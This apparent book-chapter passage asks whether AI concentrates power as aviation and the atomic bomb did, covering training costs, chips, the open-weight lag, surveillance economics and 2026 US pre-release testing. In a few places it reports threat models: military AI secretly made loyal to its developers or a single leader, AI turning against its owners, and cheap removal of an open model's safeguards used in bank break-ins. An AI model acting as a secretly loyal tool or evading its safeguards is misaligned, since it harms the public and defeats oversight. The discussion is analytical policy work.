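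That chapter takes its title from a 1933 novel by H. G. Wells. In the novel, a long war and a plague destroy the world's governments. Airmen and engineers, who still have working transport, hold a conference at Basra in Iraq and set up a world state. Their air police put down resistance with a gas that sends people to sleep. The new rulers abolish religion and govern as dictators for about a century, until a bloodless revolt removes them.

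Wells approved of his airmen, but his story also shows the flaws in the plan to give the League the world's only bombers. The League would have had the control over other states that everyone feared, and countries would have had to trust whoever commanded the bombers. Wells avoids the problem of persuading governments to give up their aircraft by destroying the governments first in his novel.

The governments at the disarmament conference in Geneva wanted different things. France wanted the protection of an international force before it disarmed. Germany demanded the same rights to weapons as everyone else. Britain wanted to keep bombers to police parts of its empire, and the United States didn't belong to the League of Nations. Germany left both the conference and the League in October 1933, nine months after Hitler came to power, and the talks had collapsed by the middle of 1934.

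The plan would have been difficult even without Hitler. Each country would have had to give up its aircraft before it knew whether the League would defend it. A country that hid a few bombers, or quickly converted some airliners, would then have had an enormous advantage. Supporters could answer that the League's own air force would deter cheats, but that would have worked only if the League's members agreed to use it.

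The idea returned during the next war, when the Allies included an international air force in their design for the United Nations at the Dumbarton Oaks conference of 1944. *Technological Internationalism and World Order* notes that the force was never created, although the UN Charter still provides for it. Enthusiasts for international control then turned from aircraft to the atomic bomb. One of them was David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission. In 1963 he admitted that the bomb's power had so impressed him and his colleagues that they had looked for one "Grand Solution" to the problems it raised. Zaidi thinks the earlier plans for aviation laid the foundation for this response.

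### Why no country ruled through the air

Baldwin was right that most bombers would get through, but wrong about the consequences. If defenders shoot down 5 per cent of the bombers on each raid, a crew has only a 21 per cent chance of surviving 30 raids (0.95³⁰). In 1940 British radar helped fighters find German bombers, and Germany had to give up its large daytime raids. Later, British and American bombers destroyed much of urban Germany, yet its government kept fighting until Allied armies had occupied most of the country.

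No country could keep the technology to itself either. France, Germany, Britain and Russia were all building aircraft within about ten years of the Wrights' first flight. In the 1930s three separate teams in Britain and Germany developed jet engines. A German engineer described the swept wing, which makes fast jets practical, at a public conference in Rome in 1935. American engineers only realised its value in 1945, when a Boeing designer visited a German research institute and wrote home telling his colleagues to study the swept wing. Mowery counts the movement of people between countries, along with publications and conferences, as a key way such knowledge spread.

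Air power has been most effective against opponents who had no aircraft or couldn't defend themselves. From 1922 the Royal Air Force ran security in Iraq and bombed villages that rebelled or refused to pay taxes. This example best supports Orwell's view that bombing planes are tyrannical. Aircraft let Britain control a large country with far fewer soldiers, but it still needed troops on the ground, local officials and a cooperative Iraqi government.

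Iraq also shows that control of the air can achieve little on its own. From 1991 to 2003, American and British aircraft patrolled large areas of the country and prevented its air force from flying there. The patrols helped people in the Kurdish north govern themselves, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power in Baghdad until an army invaded in 2003.

Control of the roads and the air became only partly concentrated. A few firms came to dominate production, drivers took the streets from pedestrians, and governments gained new powers to stop travellers and close airspace. But no company or country gained control of everyone else, and people all over the world use cars and aircraft. Each government's authority grew mainly within its own borders, which gave citizens more reason to worry about their own rulers.

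## Whether AI has the features that concentrated control

Control over earlier technologies tended to become concentrated when the technology was expensive to start using, needed a scarce input, helped rulers monitor people, or let rulers do without ordinary people's help. AI has each of these features to some extent, but the evidence is much firmer for some than for others.

### What a leading model costs

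Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records. The figure comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, discusses how AI developers could limit the pace of progress. It covers every stage of training, according to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). One reader replied that the largest Claude models could still have used more, since the claim is only about "most" models.

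Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. Training with 10^26 operations would therefore take about 70 million chip-hours, or 29,000 chips working for 100 days. At $2 an hour for each chip, it would cost roughly $140 million. Many companies and almost any government could afford that, and it is less than 1 per cent of the $20 billion it takes to develop a large airliner.

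But a company has to spend far more to stay among the leaders. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. One training run of the size estimated above would account for 1.4 per cent of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest presumably pays for running Claude for customers, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

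Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this:

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is the amount of research work done by people or AI systems, and C is the computing power available for experiments. A rival with equally good researchers but a tenth of the computing power would progress 35 per cent as fast. The exponents are one researcher's estimate, so the 35 per cent figure is rough.

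In *The AI Regime*, Moggi (2026) argues that concentration is built into the way companies now develop AI, because they get better results mainly by using more data and computing power, which favours companies that already have both. Kaplan's figures weaken this argument, because he attributes much of the improvement to better algorithms. However, if researchers need thousands of expensive experiments to find those algorithms, large companies keep their advantage.

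AI is most like the aeroplane in cost, because only a few companies can afford to compete for the lead. The evidence on spending is good, but we know much less about how cheaply a follower could copy what the leaders have done.

### Chips as the scarce input

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to the uranium in an atomic bomb. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, Frey (2025) put Nvidia's share of the market for the specialised graphics chips that developers use to train models at 92 per cent. However, Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips.

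The comparison with uranium is limited because a bomb always needs several kilograms of fissile material, while developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of AI ability with less computing. backslashN therefore worries about proposed international agreements that would monitor only large groups of chips, because smaller groups may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI has a similar weakness. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so by Kaplan's account it could miss most of the Claude models of 2026.

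AI resembles the atomic bomb in its dependence on a scarce input, though the resemblance weakens each year. A few companies clearly dominate the supply of chips. It is less clear how much this holds rivals back, since Chinese developers have stayed close behind the leaders despite American export controls.

### How far behind the followers are

Some developers publish the weights of their models so anyone can download and run them. The lag between the leading closed models and these open-weight models shows how quickly AI spreads beyond the leading companies. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago the leading closed models reached the scores that open-weight models reach now. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the lag by the length of task a model can complete, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) measures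 it by skill in computer security.

| Open-weight models compared with the closed leaders | Delay |
|---|---|
| Best model, December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Best American model, December 2026 (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 (Mozilla) | about 4.4 months |
| Computer security, autumn 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 months |

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warns against still assuming that Chinese models are six months behind in computer security. Its main example is a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American developer reported that this model could break into computer systems about as well as Mythos Preview, which its maker had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is close to Barry's estimate, and either is a short time to keep such an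 ability under control.

American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 daily exchanges with guests and hosts, and that the delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of these models. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months, so even a free model can create some dependence.

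The House committees compare this to Huawei's telephone equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. But Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and a Chinese developer can't switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded, though it can refuse to release its next model. The committees note that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

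AI spreads quickly, more like the early aeroplane, which several countries were soon building, than like the atomic bomb. The evidence for this is good for released models, but companies may be using better models internally that outsiders can't measure. The House committees also say that Chinese developers used fake accounts to collect American models' answers and train on them, so developers who are behind could fall further behind if the leading companies stopped selling access.

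### Competition and a lasting lead

Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) says that AI has concentrated economic power more than any earlier technology, and that this lets companies set rules as well as prices. The first claim is doubtful, given how few companies came to dominate the manufacture of American cars and large airliners. Stewart reports that in October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score on Epoch AI's index, with Google close behind. Companies also set rules before AI, as the car industry's influence on city traffic codes shows.

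Open-weight models add to the competition. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs such models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day by August, twice the volume that OpenAI had been processing for outside developers in March. If free models are good enough for most work, the leading companies can't charge much more than it costs to run their own.

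A short delay could still matter if AI begins to speed up its own development. The best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a follower three months behind trails by about 3.5 points. If the leaders progressed three times as fast, the same delay would leave it about 10.5 points behind.

In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar considers whether one developer could pull away from everyone else and outgrow the rest of the world economy. No company now earns 1 per cent of world output. Suppose that a company with 1 per cent doubles its output every year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. It would equal the rest of the world after about seven years, or after two years if its output grew tenfold annually. It would have to keep its lead throughout, and the United States kept its nuclear monopoly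 for only four years. Hadshar accepts that outgrowing the world is speculative, partly because AI may not speed up its own development much.

### Knowledge that used to stay with people on the spot

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because people on the spot hold much of the necessary knowledge. A shopkeeper knows what her regular customers like, but could never write it all down for head office. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this case because it can turn what the shopkeeper knows into data that someone else can own, and because it lets head office analyse far more information than human managers could.

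Their model can describe a chain of cafés. A manager who owns her café can still earn a living from it if she falls out with head office, so it is worth her while to learn what the neighbourhood wants. If head office owns the café, she has less reason to make the effort. As long as her knowledge can't leave her head, the chain produces more if she owns the café. Once AI has recorded it, head office can own both the café and the knowledge. Central ownership is then certain to produce more if

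λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

N is the number of cafés, and K is the number head office can keep track of. λ is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when head office coordinates her café with others. α is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could keep if she worked alone. The table uses 100 cafés and an α of 0.2.

| Cafés head office can keep track of | How many times coordination must multiply the value of effort |
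|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 25 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

If head office can follow only ten cafés, coordination must bring enormous gains to justify central ownership. A gain of just over 20 per cent is enough if AI lets head office follow all of them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

Their early evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each branch when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and managers there decided what each shop would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

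This fits the theory, but nearly all of it happened before modern AI, and other causes may have contributed. Chains can also raise their national share by opening in more towns, without reducing shoppers' choice in any one town. The chapter's one example of AI running a business is a small shop that Anthropic let Claude manage in 2025, which lost money.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe conditions that favour local decisions. AI still handles rare situations badly when it has little data about them. Communication delays matter too, since a spacecraft on Mars can't wait several minutes for instructions from Earth. Laws may require a human doctor or pilot, and people may prefer a human judge. AI can also give local decision-makers more knowledge. A café owner with a good open-weight model might get the kind of legal and financial advice that only a large chain could afford before, which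 would make it easier to stay independent.

The same ability makes it easier for a government to monitor people. Suppose that each of 340 million people produces 10,000 words a day in speech and messages, and that a government can record them all. At 250 words a minute, it would need 28 million people working eight hours a day to read everything. The words would come to about 4.5 trillion tokens a day, roughly a ninth of what Fireworks was already processing. An AI model that costs 10 cents per million tokens could read them all for about $165 million a year. The model would make many mistakes, but a police state might tolerate them.

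None of the three earlier machines gave a central authority this kind of knowledge. AI is closer to irrigation in Egypt, which helped officials work out how much to tax. AI can analyse huge amounts of text, but the prediction that this will make firms and governments more centralised still rests mainly on theory.

### Whether central control would slow AI down

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian, uses Hayek's argument to reach a different conclusion. He thinks central control works well when people know what they are trying to improve, and badly when they have to explore. The Soviet Union put the first person into space but fell behind when computers changed the economy. By 1980, Japanese car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones, but about two thirds of Japanese industrial research went into improving production methods. When software became more important, the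 lead passed to the United States, where the government had opened markets by acting against IBM and AT&T.

Frey thinks that AI still needs new ideas and that a few dominant companies would find fewer of them. He cites a reasoning test on which large language models scored only about 5 per cent, even after developers had made them 10,000 times larger between 2019 and 2024. That evidence is out of date. The reasoning models that sped up AI progress after September 2024 support his view that scale wasn't enough, but OpenAI, one of the largest developers, produced them first.

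The two arguments are compatible, because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mainly describe who can best run a business whose assets and methods already exist. They accept that local decisions may work better in periods of turbulence and innovation. A company could therefore become more centralised, make more money for some years and then miss the next invention. But competitors can overtake such a company only if they are free to enter its market. Frey's history gives a reason to expect overcentralised systems to fall behind others eventually, though the Soviet system lasted about seventy years, and it gives less reason to expect the people living under such systems to regain control.

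### Rulers who need neither workers nor soldiers

Hadshar's main argument is that AI could remove one reason governments have to look after the people they rule. Besides facing elections, governments benefit when people are healthy and educated, because such people produce more, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. That benefit would disappear if AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax.

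Suppose, for example, that total wages in a country are $12 trillion a year and a $10 billion school programme raises them by 1 per cent. If the government takes a quarter of wages in tax, it gains $30 billion, three times what it spent. If wages had first fallen by nine-tenths, it would gain only $3 billion, less than the programme cost. Wages might not fall, as the earlier discussion of pay showed. But if they stayed the same while the economy grew tenfold, the $30 billion would matter much less to the government, and a general strike would probably do it less harm.

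Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. Amazon employs 1.5 million people, and anyone who wants to do something on that scale has to persuade workers to take part. Soldiers can also refuse orders. When hardliners tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed within days. Hadshar describes several ways a small group might use military AI to avoid this problem. Its developers could train it to obey one leader rather than the law or secretly make it loyal to themselves, or someone could hack into it.

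Other papers from 2025 make related arguments. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare the income a government could get from AI to an oil state's income from oil. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need people to run them, and that each institution that replaces its staff with AI weakens that reason a little. On this account, people could lose power without anyone planning to seize it.

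The history of mass armies gives this argument some support, because they made great powers dependent on ordinary people for a time. The evidence from oil is more disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that countries did not generally become less democratic as their oil and mineral income grew. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil had helped autocrats stay in power since the 1970s, when governments took control of it from foreign companies. If they are right, it may matter a great deal whether a government owns the AI systems or taxes their private owners.

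If AI let a government do without nearly all its people, it would differ from all the earlier machines. Carmakers, airlines and bomb factories all employed large workforces, and car owners paid taxes. The evidence for this feature is the weakest, because no government has ever been able to do without nearly all its people. Employment is still high, and no army has replaced most of its soldiers with AI.

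### Objections, and the case for open models

Hadshar lists several reasons why power might stay widely shared. AI may never become capable enough to replace most people. Voters, courts and newspapers would resist losing their influence, and so would most powerful people, because only a few could end up in control. Someone planning a coup might also fear that the AI would turn against its owners.

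She also considers possible advantages of concentrated control. A single developer would have no rival to race against and might take more care over safety. A completely secure ruler would have less reason to silence critics. Hadshar doubts that these benefits would outweigh the drawbacks, because a secure ruler would also have no reason to keep promises. Trying to become the only developer could also make the race more dangerous.

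Yann LeCun told TIME in 2024 that concentrated power through closed AI systems was a much greater danger than the other risks people worry about. He expects AI assistants to supply most of what people read and learn. If a few companies control the assistants, they can influence what everyone believes. So he wants open models for the same reason people want a varied press.

The competition from open-weight models in 2026 supports LeCun on control over a market. It also makes it harder for one company's assistant to become everyone's source of information. But a government that wants to read its people's messages can also download a free model, and may find it easier to use than one whose owner could refuse. Open models don't make workers more necessary, and could speed up workers' loss of bargaining power by making automation cheaper.

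Openness has other drawbacks. The House committees report that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also describe a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Hadshar suggests sharing the best systems widely when this is safe, and otherwise giving access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors.

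### The American government's power over new models

The United States government gained some control over new AI models in 2026 without owning any of the companies that make them. An executive order in June set up a "voluntary framework" that lets officials test leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order says it doesn't require a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

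Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that these arrangements amount to licensing in practice. This makes AI more like airliners, which can't carry passengers without a certificate, than like cars before 1966. AI is still much less tightly controlled than the atomic bomb, since a 1946 law made the American government the owner of all the country's fissile material.

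Aircraft makers can read the rules they have to meet, but in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about its AI testing framework. The June withdrawal is good evidence that officials can stop a release, but outsiders know little about how they decide. Officials also have power only over companies they can reach, so they can delay an American model but not a Chinese one. Mozilla reports that Washington considered a ban in the summer and decided against it.

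Members of Congress have proposed putting such powers into law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had passed by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hadshar warns that stronger oversight can make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials to do so. That risk is greater while only the officials know the rules.
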